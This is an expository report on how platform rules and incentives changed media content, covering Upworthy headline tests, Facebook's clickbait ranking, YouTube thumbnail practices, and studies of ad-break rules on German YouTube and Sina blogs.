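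Researchers working from the same archive sometimes disagree on details. Robertson and colleagues found a small penalty for positive words, while Gligorić and colleagues found none that they could distinguish from zero. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found that naming a social group increases clicks on top of the effect of negative language. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used Upworthy's tests to examine a wide range of cues from earlier research and industry advice, after checking with human judges that text-analysis software measured the cues properly. The cues did affect clicks, but often in the opposite direction to the advice, so writers who followed it might sometimes have reduced their clicks.

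Upworthy had a particular readership and an unusual style. *Reading dies in complexity* analysed 7,371 headline experiments that a more conventional publication, The Washington Post, ran in 2021 and 2022. Simpler headlines got more clicks, again by small margins. Harvard Magazine notes that for a paper with millions of daily readers, a small margin can mean hundreds of thousands more people reading an article. Journalists in a related study paid as much attention to complex headlines as to simple ones, so their own reactions would have been a poor guide to what readers clicked.

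### Vague headlines, concrete headlines and why a formula wears out

Upworthy was best known for the "curiosity gap", a headline that makes readers want an answer but withholds it until they click. One of its founders' first successes came from renaming a video from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby ...". The video attracted 17 million views.

Earlier experiments on curiosity headlines had produced contradictory results. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine comparisons of these headlines with plain summaries, of which three favoured the summaries, two favoured curiosity and four found no clear difference. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the result depended on how much a headline gave away.

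To test this, they scored each headline on a scale from 0 to 5 for how concrete its words are. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and any named person or place counts as 5. The scores correlated reasonably well (0.61) with the ratings of 176 people. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias then analysed 8,977 sets of headlines, each set sharing an article and an image, and estimated how the effect of concreteness changed with the set's average score, $m$:

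$$\text{effect of a more concrete headline} = 0.168 - 0.058\,m$$

Concreteness raised the log-odds of a click when $m$ was low, meaning the set's headlines were vaguer. The effect fell to zero at an $m$ of about 2.9 and was negative above that. In the vaguest sets, the more concrete headlines had a predicted click rate of 0.91%, against 0.86% for the less concrete ones. In the most concrete sets, the vaguer headlines had the higher predicted rate, 1.17% against 1.06%. The advantage of concreteness was statistically clear only when $m$ was below 2.58, which covers 8.7% of the sets, and the advantage of vagueness only when $m$ was above 3.06, which covers 50.9%.

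This implies that a successful formula eventually stops working if people keep applying it. Suppose a newsroom's headlines average 3.5. The vaguer ones will tend to win its tests, so its writers learn to reveal less and the average drops. Each further drop brings a smaller gain, until the gain disappears at around 2.9. If the newsroom keeps making its headlines vaguer after that, it will start to lose clicks, even if its readers haven't changed.

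Aubin Le Quéré and Matias did not watch any newsroom go through these steps, so this remains an inference from the shape of the curve. Upworthy hadn't gone that far in most tests, since about half of its sets were on the side of the curve where vaguer headlines did better. Its audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. The scale also measures how concrete the words are, which is only a rough guide to how much a headline leaves out. For example, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby" uses concrete words but leaves out what they got.

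Readers might also tire of a style they see everywhere. The formula can't capture this, because each visitor saw only one headline from a set. Robertson and colleagues offer some evidence for it: stories that Upworthy published later got fewer clicks, and on the scale of their model the decline was about twenty times as large as the effect of negative words. They suggest that the headlines worked best while they were new. But publication dates weren't randomised, and over those two years Upworthy also changed its page layout and drew a different mix of readers. Nieman Lab reported that emotional words had lost some of their force, but this result doesn't show that, because the coefficient describes clicks on all headlines.

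### Did testing change what people wrote?

Upworthy was already teaching the curiosity-gap style in 2012, before the archive's first recorded test in January 2013, so the data can't show that testing created the style. The data also can't show what Upworthy's writers would have produced without tests, because the company tested every article and there was no similar newsroom to compare it with.

The results give some reason to doubt that writers learned much from individual tests. In a median test, a headline got about 50 clicks, so a negative word that raised clicks by 2.3% would have added roughly one, too few for an editor to notice on a dashboard. Although negative words did better, Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words (2.83% of all words) than negative ones (2.62%), perhaps partly because the company presented itself as a positive news outlet. If test results did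 influence writers, they more likely did so through a few spectacular successes that everyone in the office knew about.

Upworthy's headline style is well attested as having spread to other publishers, but the evidence here is mostly observational. Matias and colleagues write that many publishers adopted headlines like Upworthy's most successful ones, while others complained. In March 2015, Upworthy co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". These are credible accounts from people close to events, but they don't show how many headlines changed, or how many imitators were copying test results rather than whatever was popular on Facebook.

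Facebook contributed to the rise of clickbait. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) wrote on the company's behalf that posts with clickbait headlines got many clicks, which led Facebook to show them to more people and higher up in the News Feed, its ranked stream of posts. Quartz's *Facebook can’t kill clickbait* later blamed Facebook for the whole phenomenon, which overstates what the company conceded. Still, a publisher that won clicks with a vague headline also got more exposure from the ranking.

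The same announcement began Facebook's campaign against clickbait, which it defined as a link whose headline encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. In a survey, 80% of the time people had preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook would now consider whether people came straight back after clicking a link, and would treat many clicks with few likes, comments or shares as a bad sign. YouTube had made a similar move from clicks to watch time two years earlier.

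The survey doesn't contradict the Upworthy tests, even though vaguer headlines won many of them. People can dislike a kind of headline in general and still click on a particular one.

In August 2016, Facebook acknowledged that some Pages, the accounts run by publishers and other organisations, still relied on clickbait (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*). Staff had gone through tens of thousands of headlines and marked those that withheld essential information ("You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…") or exaggerated the article ("Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!"). Software then learned which phrases were typical of those headlines, much as an email filter learns to recognise spam. Facebook would lower the ranking of all links from Pages and websites that consistently used such headlines, and lift the penalty if they stopped. Nieman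 Lab reported that in 2017 Facebook began judging posts individually and planned to cover languages other than English.

A penalty that ends when a publisher changes its ways gives publishers a reason to adapt, and two studies measured whether they responded to Facebook. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the print and online headlines of major American newspapers and found that the online versions were more emotional and more politically slanted. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved closer to that of the print ones. Print headlines are a useful comparison because the same newspapers wrote them without a feed in mind. Shen's result concerns political slant and doesn't show that newspapers also stopped withholding information. The measured shift would also include the effect of anything else that influenced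 online headlines at that moment.

The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a research centre at Jönköping International Business School in Sweden, described a study of how news outlets used clickbait on social media. Up to a point, outlets that posted more clickbait got more clicks, likes and shares. The benefit ran out when clickbait reached 21% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Outlets experimented to find the limit and copied one another, so they were adjusting to each other as well as to the platform. Because the study observed what outlets chose to post, these thresholds are less certain than experimental results would be, but they fit the idea that a formula works only until there is too much of it.

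Upworthy's decline has at least three plausible, overlapping causes. Its readers may have tired of the style. The company also changed its editorial practices around the time of Koechley's apology. And Facebook was giving a lower ranking to the kind of headlines Upworthy was known for, a change that the Reno News & Review called catastrophic for the company. According to a blog post by the book-summary company Blinkist, headlines that plainly described the story began to do better in Upworthy's data. That would suggest that readers' tastes changed first, but the post is undated and gives no figures.

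Later changes at Facebook make the history of curiosity headlines even harder to interpret. Facebook reduced the visibility of news in general between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). A publisher that dropped curiosity headlines in those years may have done so because Facebook was sending it fewer readers regardless of its headline style.

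## How did creators design thumbnails and video titles?

Upworthy tested headlines and images together, and people browsing YouTube similarly choose videos by their thumbnails and titles. If they don't click, the quality of the video makes no difference. The thumbnail still matters after the click, because it sets their expectations. Rene Ritchie, YouTube's head of editorial, told The Ringer (2026) that viewers "feel burned and drop out quickly" when a video doesn't live up to its thumbnail.

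When a platform ranks videos by watch time, a more dramatic thumbnail that raises a video's click-through rate from 5% to 6% helps its creator only if the average viewing time falls by less than a sixth. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos mainly by clicks, so creators could exaggerate with much less risk.

### From still frames to shocked faces

According to The Ringer, YouTube originally assigned each video a still frame automatically and began letting creators upload their own images in 2012. Jeff Geerling, in *How I make thumbnails for YouTube*, recalls that still frames were harder to use as clickbait and calls what followed "a race to the bottom". He doesn't blame viewers who install DeArrow, a tool that replaces creators' titles and thumbnails with plainer ones. But he thinks anyone who wants more than a few hundred views has to work on their titles and thumbnails.

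By 2015, custom thumbnails were also influencing the automatic ones given to creators who uploaded no image. Yang and Tsai (2015), in *Improving YouTube video thumbnails with deep neural nets*, describe software that took one frame from each second of a video, scored the frames and offered the best. They trained it with custom thumbnails from popular videos as good examples and random frames as bad ones. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new automatic thumbnails more than 65% of the time.

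Many creators put their own faces in their thumbnails. Ritchie, who made videos before he joined YouTube, was shy about this but found that people responded to it. The Ringer links the open-mouthed expression known as "YouTube Face" partly to reaction videos, in which people film themselves watching or trying something. Its best-known user is MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson), whose channel had about 14 million subscribers in 2019, when Chucky Appleby began making his thumbnails. Appleby brightened the colours, enlarged Donaldson's face because thumbnails are often tiny, and gave it ridiculous expressions. By November 2022 the channel had 112 million subscribers, but its stunts had also become far more expensive, so the thumbnails alone don't explain the growth.

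YouTube encouraged the style to some extent. Its *Thumbnail & title tips* suggests "a shocked face" as something that might appeal to casual viewers and advises creators to keep designs simple and any text easy to read.

MarketingProfs reports that among thumbnails for the 740 most popular videos of 2020, 72% had a human face and 70% had text. VEED's *Youtube AI Experiments* used software to group the thumbnails of 100 videos from YouTube's trending page in October 2021, and one group consisted of exaggerated faces showing disgust or fury. Neither sample included unpopular videos, so these findings don't show whether such features helped videos succeed.

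Titles often withheld something, as Upworthy's headlines had. *Clickbait in YouTube Prevention, Detection and Analysis of the Bait* (Mowar and Jain, 2021) gives "You Won't Believe" and "X Reasons Why" as typical phrases. MrBeast's titles usually worked differently. "$10,000 Every Day You Survive Prison" describes the stunt plainly and leaves out only how it ends. This suits a platform that rewards watch time, because viewers have to stay until the end to find out, whereas an Upworthy headline only had to get a click.

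### How MrBeast settled the thumbnail before filming

MrBeast explains his methods to new employees in *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, a 36-page handbook that leaked in September 2024 (Tubefilter, *MrBeast's leaked production guide is a reminder*, 2024). He probably wrote it around 2022, judging by the employees and videos it mentions (Passionfruit, *'How to Succeed at MrBeast Production' Handbook Leaked*).

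He gives his staff three measures to care about: "Click Thru Rate (CTR), Average View Duration (AVD), and Average View Percentage (AVP)". He says the last, the share of a video that the average viewer watches, matters least to them. He writes that click-through rate "is what dictates what we do for videos." He compares two stunts that would take similar time and effort. He thinks nobody would click on "I Spent 50 Hours In My Front Yard", while spending 50 hours in ketchup would be "easily 100x more viral". He would also change "I Spent" to "I Survived", which sounds more extreme.

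When a video is scheduled, perhaps 45 days ahead, the producers usually need a sketch of the thumbnail and an outline of the contents before they can start work. The title and thumbnail count as "critical components", meaning there is no video without them, and the crew has to film footage that matches them. If the thumbnail shows a giant yellow bouncy castle beside tall buildings but the video shows a red one in a field, viewers will feel cheated and leave.

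He pays most attention to the first minute. Of the 60 million people who clicked on one video, 21 million (35%) left within the first minute, which he considered better than most channels manage. He guesses that if the opening had been badly lit and hadn't matched the title, only about 20 million people would still have been watching at that point, instead of 39 million. He also compares two videos of nearly equal length, one with 120 million views and the other with 45 million. People watched the more popular one for 1 minute 38 seconds longer on average, and he credits its success to this. That's plausible, but a better idea could have brought in more clicks as well as longer viewing, and comparing two videos isn't enough to show whether longer viewing caused the difference in views.

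MrBeast's handbook is good evidence of adaptation because his company chose and built its videos to fit titles and thumbnails, whereas Upworthy's writers put new headlines on stories that already existed. Still, he didn't base every decision on data. He tells staff that the goal of the content is "to excite me", and defends lifting a house into place by crane as "arguably from a data standpoint illogical" but worth it for the impression it left. Few creators had the budget to work this way, so his company shows how far the practice could go but is weak evidence of how common it was.

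### Swaps, outside tools and YouTube's own test

For years creators tested thumbnails and titles by uploading a video and swapping the image or title if its figures looked poor. Outside tools offered to do this for them. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, many of these tools show one version after another and judge them only by click-through rate. Showing versions in turn is risky because a video's first viewers are more likely to know the channel already, so a thumbnail shown on the first day has a friendlier audience than its replacement. The suspect Upworthy tests had a similar fault.

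YouTube's own testing tool shows up to three versions at the same time to different viewers. A few creators were trying it by September 2023, and in June 2024 YouTube (2024) opened it, for thumbnails only, to everyone with access to advanced features. *YouTube creators can now test multiple video titles* (Weatherbed, 2025) reports that a small group got title tests in July 2025 and the rest of the eligible creators got them that December. Most creators therefore worked out their thumbnail style in the 2010s without the kind of randomised test that Upworthy had in 2013.

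The tool picks the version with the most watch time, which PPC Land defines as watch time per impression. A thumbnail that draws fewer clicks can therefore win if the people who click watch longer.

A test can take up to two weeks and often has no winner, in which case YouTube keeps the first version the creator uploaded. YouTube advises creators to test versions that differ a lot, since similar ones take longer to tell apart. The team behind the channel AI in Context doesn't usually wait that long, because it finds that its results settle after about six hours. It also drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. Upworthy's editors also stopped tests when they had seen enough. With a new video, the version that is winning after six hours may mostly reflect what the channel's existing fans like.

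In 2023 MrBeast tested his usual open-mouthed thumbnails against closed-mouth versions, and said that in every test the "less cringe expression won". He showed YouTube's "winner" badges beside the closed-mouth versions but published no figures, as Creative Bloq's *Are 'shocked face' YouTube thumbnails finally over?* notes. He also said that many other creators then switched to closed mouths. Appleby's explanation is that the old expression "was fine in the beginning" but people got sick of it once everybody copied it. There is no comparable test from 2019, so it's also possible that the open mouth was never the better choice.

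Other channels did without faces. Derek Muller of the science channel Veritasium told The Ringer that his team's research had "not found faces to be that important". Search Engine Journal describes a dataset of more than 300,000 "viral" videos from 2025. According to WhyShy's *Do Faces Help YouTube Thumbnails?* (2025), thumbnails with faces in that dataset did about as well as those without, and the differences between subjects were larger. Since the dataset contains only successful videos, it can't show whether a face makes success more likely.

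### What researchers found on the page

Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, recorded what YouTube recommended in January 2022. Using a new laptop, they searched for 12 terms popular with children, such as "Minecraft" and "MrBeast", and opened the first video for each. They then clicked a random recommendation 20 times per term, saving the 12 thumbnails displayed each time. They had considered clicking the most eye-catching thumbnail instead, but so many were eye-catching that they couldn't agree on a rule for choosing.

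Trained students coded the resulting 2,880 thumbnails. They found "visual loudness", such as saturated colours, large capital letters or huge faces, in 79.1% of them, and "drama and intrigue" in 91.5%. These totals include mild cases; the students rated loudness as clear or dominant in 32.2% of the thumbnails and drama in 35.8%. Loudness rose slightly as the clicks went on, and most other features didn't change. The sample covers only what YouTube offered after a dozen searches, many of them for video games, so it doesn't represent YouTube as a whole.

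A loud thumbnail can be accurate, but some thumbnails misrepresent the video. For *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026), Naveed, Pervez and colleagues collected videos from eight countries and had two people compare each thumbnail with its video. Of the 2,843 videos they kept, 1,359 had misleading thumbnails. Those videos had 7.6 billion views in total, an average of about 5.6 million each. Some of the thumbnails showed celebrities in jail or hospital with invented speech bubbles, and others advertised a divorce that the video never confirmed. Deceptive titles were rare by comparison.

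These figures don't measure how common misleading thumbnails are, because Naveed and colleagues deliberately gathered about as many misleading videos as honest ones, partly by following YouTube's recommendations from one misleading video to the next. They also discarded every video on which the two annotators disagreed. *YTClickbait21K* (2026), another collection of labelled videos, keeps disputed cases and uses the label chosen by most of its three annotators. Naveed and colleagues' data does show that misleading videos can stay up for a long time. The misleading ones were 442 days old on average, and only 65 videos disappeared from the dataset over seven weeks, although YouTube's policy bans misleading thumbnails.

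*The good, the bad and the bait* (Zannettou, Chatzis and colleagues, 2018) examined whether YouTube's recommender avoided clickbait. The researchers gathered data on 206,000 videos, labelled some by hand and trained a model to label the rest. They concluded that the recommender did not account for clickbait and could therefore recommend misleading videos. However, they could only study the recommender from outside, and a recommender might penalise disappointing videos through watch time without measuring clickbait directly.

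### Did thumbnails grow more alike?

Many creators believe thumbnails have become more alike. Orr Piamenta, who makes videos as Pinely, told The Ringer that "thumbnails used to be more varied" and that copying the biggest YouTuber had come to seem the safest choice. He may be right, but no study seems to have measured the change over the years. *Mi YouTube es Su YouTube?* (2020) compares the thumbnails of trending videos between countries, and Radesky and colleagues' study tracks a trend over 20 clicks.

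In a July 2026 study of 500 videos that did far better than their channels' average, vidIQ (2026) found that 360 thumbnails (72%) had text. MarketingProfs reported nearly the same share, 70%, for 2020. These figures don't show whether thumbnail design changed, because the two samples were chosen differently and thumbnails with text can look very different from one another.

The claim that thumbnails converged rests on impressions. Testing it properly would require random samples of thumbnails as they looked when each video came out, and no one has yet done this with archived images. The thumbnails now on YouTube won't work because creators replace old ones, a practice that YouTube's *Optimize & evolve your content* encourages. A video from 2014 may now have a thumbnail from last year.

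### Do changes work only through viewers?

*Engagement dynamics and sensitivity analysis of YouTube videos* (Hoiles, Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) is the best available test of YouTube's claim that a new title or thumbnail affects ranking only through viewers' responses. The researchers had daily records from 2007 to 2015 for about 6 million videos managed by BroadbandTV, a company that represents YouTube channels. For videos whose creators had changed something, they compared average daily views in the week before and the week after the change.

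| Change | Share of videos whose views rose |
|---|---|
| New thumbnail | 53% |
| New title | 52% |
| New keywords | 50% |
| None | 35% |

Changing a video's tags, which are keywords that viewers don't normally see, went with nearly the same rise as changing its thumbnail or title. Perhaps YouTube's software used tags directly in those years, although YouTube now calls them unimportant. Or creators may have edited videos that were about to gain views anyway, or changed several things at once. Either way, most of the gap between 35% and 53% can't safely be credited to viewers liking the new thumbnail.

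Hoiles and colleagues also looked at where the extra views came from for videos that gained views. After a title change, the typical video got 24% more views from YouTube search and 13% more from related videos. After a thumbnail change, it got about 12% more from search and 20% more from related videos. The thumbnail result fits YouTube's explanation well, because a picture has no words to match against a search. The title result may also have another explanation. YouTube's search ranking depends partly on the title's wording, so a new title can change a video's ranking before any viewer reacts to it.

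Titles affect people even when YouTube's ranking isn't involved. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit posts that shared YouTube videos between 2018 and 2022. About 21% used the original title almost unchanged, and posts with heavily rewritten titles scored higher on average. People who rewrite titles may also be better at choosing videos and communities, so the study also compared posts about similar videos with similar view counts. A model trained on the titles of such pairs picked the more popular post 74% of the time.

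So YouTube's explanation seems right for recommendations and incomplete for search. It also leaves out that YouTube decides which viewer responses count. In Veritasium's 2019 video *My Video Went Viral. Here's Why*, Muller argued that the algorithm, rather than viewers' preferences, drives views, and that clickable titles and thumbnails had become the only way to go viral. He called this a hypothesis, and it is at least partly right, because when a platform switches from counting clicks to counting watch time, a different thumbnail can win even if viewers behave exactly as before.

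## Did platform rules change the length and subjects of videos and posts?

A creator can replace a thumbnail in a minute, even years after the video came out, but changing a video's length or subject means making a different video, so creators need a stronger reason to do it. YouTube gave them one in 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time. Some creators shortened their videos to raise retention, the share of a video that people watch, while others lengthened theirs because they expected longer videos to get more watch time.

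YouTube told both groups that they had misread the change. A short video gained nothing just because people finished it, and a long one, such as a comedy sketch that drags on, could lose viewers. YouTube advised creators to avoid "questionable optimization strategies" and keep making videos their audience loved. It didn't report how many creators had changed their videos, or what happened to those who did.

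YouTube's advertising rules also gave creators a reason to care about length. The rules had a threshold at exactly ten minutes, so their effect is much easier to detect than that of a ranking goal.

### The ten-minute trick

Creators who earn advertising money on YouTube choose where ads may interrupt their videos, and YouTube's software decides whether a given viewer sees one. For years, a video shorter than ten minutes could have only one ad break, while a video of ten minutes or more could have as many as its creator liked. People called this the "ten minutes trick".

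The economist Anna Kerkhof studied its effects in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024), published in *The Economic Journal*. A longer working version (Kerkhof, 2021) cites anecdotal estimates that creators earned three to five dollars per 1,000 views for each ad. At those rates, a video with 100,000 views would earn $300 to $500 from one ad and $900 to $1,500 from three, if every viewer saw all of them.

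Many creators didn't know about the ten-minute rule for ad breaks. YouTube's old editing tool showed the option, a small extra box, only once a video had reached ten minutes, and creators had to type in the time of each break. In November 2015 YouTube launched a new tool that always showed the option and let creators drag ad breaks along a timeline. The rule stayed the same, but far more creators now knew about it. Kerkhof found no advance announcement of the new tool on YouTube's blog for creators.

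### What German channels did next

Kerkhof collected the upload histories of active German channels and kept those whose median video was shorter than ten minutes before the new tool was introduced. This left 15,877 channels and 1,349,267 videos from January 2013 to January 2017. She removed news and politics because YouTube later removed ads from many such videos.

She found that before November 2015 the number of videos changed smoothly around the ten-minute mark, with no sign that anyone was aiming for it. Afterwards, a cluster appeared just above ten minutes. It was pronounced among channels whose videos had already been fairly long and barely visible among channels that made very short ones. The share of videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes rose on channels that carried ads, but not on channels without them.

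This is good evidence that the ad rule changed the length of videos. A ranking algorithm that rewards watch time gives a creator little reason to prefer a video of 10:05 to one of 9:55, but the ad rule makes those ten seconds valuable. A general fashion for longer videos wouldn't produce a cluster at ten minutes, and it would probably have lengthened videos on the channels without ads too.

The number of ad breaks rose less sharply. In a random sample of 500 channels, the average number of breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose from 0.86 to 1.04. The share of those videos with more than one break rose from 17.7% to 20.7%, so most still had no more than one, although their length allowed more.

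### Did the longer videos cover different subjects?

Kerkhof measured a video's subject by the keywords its creator attached to it. For each month and category, such as sport or music, she ranked the keywords by the views their videos had attracted and called the top 1% mainstream. Views were very concentrated in these keywords. In April 2015, the top 1% of the 13,555 keywords in "Science & Technology" accounted for 45.1% of the views. A video counted as mainstream if it had at least one mainstream keyword, as about 45% of videos did.

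Kerkhof's main analysis covered 10,599 channels that carried ads and compared creators who moved to videos longer than ten minutes with those who didn't. She counted 2,513 channels as having moved because their share of ten-to-fourteen-minute videos had risen by at least five percentage points. Compared with the other 8,086, their use of mainstream subjects hardly changed.

But that comparison is misleading if the creators who lengthened their videos were also the most interested in money, since they might have chosen popular subjects anyway. To address this, Kerkhof used the length of creators' videos before the new tool as an instrument, the economists' term for a variable that here made some creators more likely to pass ten minutes for reasons unrelated to ambition. A creator who usually made eight-minute videos could reach ten far more easily than one who made three-minute videos. She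 argues that because neither had known about the rule, the difference in their usual video length came from style and habit.

Each extra minute of earlier length raised a creator's chance of moving past the threshold by 2.9 percentage points, and lowered the chance that a video was mainstream by 0.6 points. To see how these figures combine, take two groups of 1,000 creators, one of which used to make videos a minute longer. About 29 more creators in that group pass the threshold, and its average mainstream share falls by 0.6 points. If the whole fall comes from those 29, each of them must have changed a lot:

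$$\frac{1000 \times 0.6}{29} \approx 21 \text{ percentage points}$$

Kerkhof's published estimate is a fall of about 20 percentage points. *Werbung und Themenvielfalt auf YouTube* (Kerkhof, 2024), a German summary of the research, gives 22.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Both figures are about half of the original 45%. They apply to creators who lengthened their videos because ten minutes was within reach, not to those who would have made longer videos anyway or those who never would.

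The method works only if earlier video length was not linked to changes in subject for any other reason. Kerkhof tested this by checking each month separately. Before November 2015, creators with longer videos showed no clear trend towards or away from mainstream subjects compared with other creators. Afterwards they moved away, and the gap widened. The shift also came almost entirely from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had enough viewers to make additional ads worthwhile.

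The mainstream share fell mainly because creators uploaded more videos overall, and to a lesser extent because they made fewer mainstream ones. Creators who gained the option of more ads uploaded about two more videos a month, a 47% increase. They made about 0.15 fewer mainstream videos a month, a drop of about 35% by Kerkhof's estimate.

### Why more ads might lead to less popular subjects

Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers put up with fewer ad breaks when they can easily find a similar video elsewhere. Thousands of channels make gaming videos and make-up tutorials, so viewers tired of interruptions can switch. A creator with an unusual subject has fewer rivals and can show more ads before people leave.

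Some of Kerkhof's other results fit this account. Creators who gained the option became about 20 percentage points less likely to use keywords that many other creators used. Their comments came from a smaller group of people who returned more often, which suggests a steadier audience. She concedes that other mechanisms are possible, for example that people with unusual interests mind ads less.

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, because keywords are a rough guide to a video's subject. The top mainstream keywords in her German summary include "deutsch", "video", "test" and "Anleitung" (instructions), which describe a language or a format more than a subject, so a creator who stopped adding "deutsch" could seem to have left the mainstream. The estimates for single categories are also erratic. For film and animation, the fall is 92 points, twice the average share of mainstream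 videos. A creator who goes from eight minutes to ten also has more time to fill, not just room for more ads, so some of the change may come from choosing subjects that suit the extra time.

German YouTube as a whole did not clearly become more varied either. The number of different keywords nearly doubled in the fifteen months after the new tool was introduced, but videos were slightly more concentrated on the most-used keywords than before. Kerkhof suggests that newcomers copying popular channels may have offset the shift.

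Likes as a share of all likes and dislikes fell four percentage points from 91%, while views rose about 20% in the simple comparison. The instrumental-variable estimate of the rise was larger, but it became statistically weak once Kerkhof allowed each channel its own trend. People may have disliked the extra ads while enjoying the videos. Kerkhof also suggests that YouTube, which takes a share of the advertising money, may have ranked videos with more ads higher. YouTube denies that its recommender has information on which videos earn money, but longer videos can collect more watch time, so they might have ranked higher even if ads played no part.

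### Chinese bloggers moved the other way

An earlier study, Sun and Zhu's *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (2013), found that advertising money had the opposite effect. In September 2007 Sina.com, one of China's largest websites, announced that it would place ads on blogs and give bloggers half of the revenue. Bloggers could not have prepared for the plan because Sina had kept it secret. The study compared 4,200 bloggers who joined with 26,974 who didn't, using 4.4 million posts from May 2007 to January 2009.

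Sun and Zhu counted a post as popular if it had one of the month's 150 most-viewed tags, the labels that bloggers attach to posts. Before Sina announced the programme, 27.9% of the average participant's posts were popular, against 12.1% for non-participants. After Sina opened it to everyone in April 2008, the figures were 41.2% and 12.5%. The gap grew by about 13 percentage points, which matches Sun and Zhu's preferred estimate. That estimate accounts for lasting differences between bloggers and for their choice to join, while a simpler method gave 9 points. About half of the increase came from three subjects: the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive material.

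Participants' posts did not get worse by the measures Sun and Zhu used. Readers bookmarked them more often, and they included more pictures. They also grew from about 1,003 characters to 1,088, while non-participants' posts shrank from 534 to 419. Length and pictures measure effort more than quality, but the bookmarks are some evidence that readers valued the posts.

Sina's terms gave bloggers a reason to write about popular subjects. It paid every blogger the same rate, at first about 69 cents per 1,000 views, so bloggers earned more by attracting more readers. Applicants also needed at least 700 page views a week for four weeks. Bloggers previously below that level shifted towards popular subjects somewhat more than those above it, as one would expect if some were trying to qualify.

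| | Sun and Zhu: Sina blogs | Kerkhof: German YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Bloggers could earn ad money for the first time | Creators learned they could place more than one ad break |
| What the reader or viewer saw | A small pop-up that vanished in two or three seconds | An interruption before or during the video |
| Share of popular or mainstream items before | 20% | 45% |
| Estimated change | Up 13 points | Down about 20 points |

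Kerkhof thinks both results can be right because the ads were so different. Hardly anyone would leave a blog over a pop-up that disappears by itself, so Sina's bloggers had good reason to write for the largest audience. Ad breaks in a video do drive viewers away, especially when there is something similar to watch.

Suppose a creator can make either a gaming video that would attract 10,000 viewers or a boat-repair video that would attract 6,000. With one unobtrusive ad, the gaming video gets 10,000 ad views and the boat-repair video gets 6,000. If there are three ad breaks instead, and half the gaming audience leaves for another channel but only a tenth of the boat-repair audience does, the gaming video gets 5,000 × 3 = 15,000 ad views and the boat-repair video gets 5,400 × 3 = 16,200. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a creator who wants to make money could choose either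 subject.

The starting points also differed, since Sina's bloggers went from no advertising money to some, while Kerkhof's creators could already earn from one ad per video. Getting paid for the first time may draw people towards popular subjects, and being allowed to show more ads may later lead some of them away from those subjects. The two studies also covered different countries, media and years, so the type of ad is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

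### Padding to ten minutes, then to eight

By 2018 many English-language creators were openly making longer videos. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* quotes the comedian Cody Ko, whose videos had grown from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. YouTube had removed ads from some of his videos after advertisers complained about offensive material. He estimated that 60% of viewers probably wouldn't see an ad, so he thought several ad breaks improved his chances of being paid for each view. He also believed the algorithm favored longer videos.

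Others cited either ranking or pay. Whistle Sports, a video network, told Digiday that it wanted watch time because YouTube favoured it. Fine Brothers Entertainment, whose main channel had more than 17 million subscribers, studied when people stopped watching and moved its ad break in an 11-minute video from the seventh or eighth minute to the fifth or sixth. These accounts show that creators changed length on purpose, which the cluster in Kerkhof's data only suggested. They can't separate the ranking motive from the pay motive, because someone like Ko had both in mind and a longer video helped with both.

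In July 2020 YouTube lowered the minimum video length for mid-roll ads, which interrupt a video, from ten minutes to eight. It also switched these ads on by default, including for creators who had opted out, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. Creators who still didn't want them had to opt out again.

After the change, publishers told Digiday that some channels had extended clips or replayed them at the end to reach ten minutes (*YouTube's lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*). Reaching the threshold could require an extra segment, and sometimes more performers. One publisher said that mid-roll ads typically raised a video's revenue by about half, much less than the tripling that the number of ads would imply, but enough to pay for some filler. Another found about 500 videos between eight and ten minutes long on one of its channels, all of which could now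 carry the ads without any new work.

The filmmaker Lewis McGregor wrote in PremiumBeat's *YouTube Creators Set to Earn Extra Income with Change to Ads* (2020) that people often complained in the comments about bloated videos, and that stretching a perfect nine-minute video by a minute was tedious for its maker.

If pay had set the length of these videos, the cluster just above ten minutes should have moved to just above eight. The publishers who spoke to Digiday expected their videos to get shorter, though they might still have kept some at ten minutes for watch time. The eight-minute rule still applies, according to YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*. TikTok set a similar minimum for short video in 2023, when a new payment programme covered only videos longer than a minute. That gave creators a reason to stretch a 50-second video, just as YouTube's earlier ten-minute rule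 had given them a reason to stretch a nine-minute one.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best causal evidence on length and subject concerns pay rules. These rules are public, start on known dates and affect some creators more than others, which gives researchers a comparison group. A ranking change usually reaches everyone at once, and the platform keeps its details secret. Facebook's January 2018 change is a partial exception because internal documents about it later leaked, but those documents mostly record what people told Facebook.

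Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to help people interact with friends and family instead of passively consuming videos and news. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found another motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

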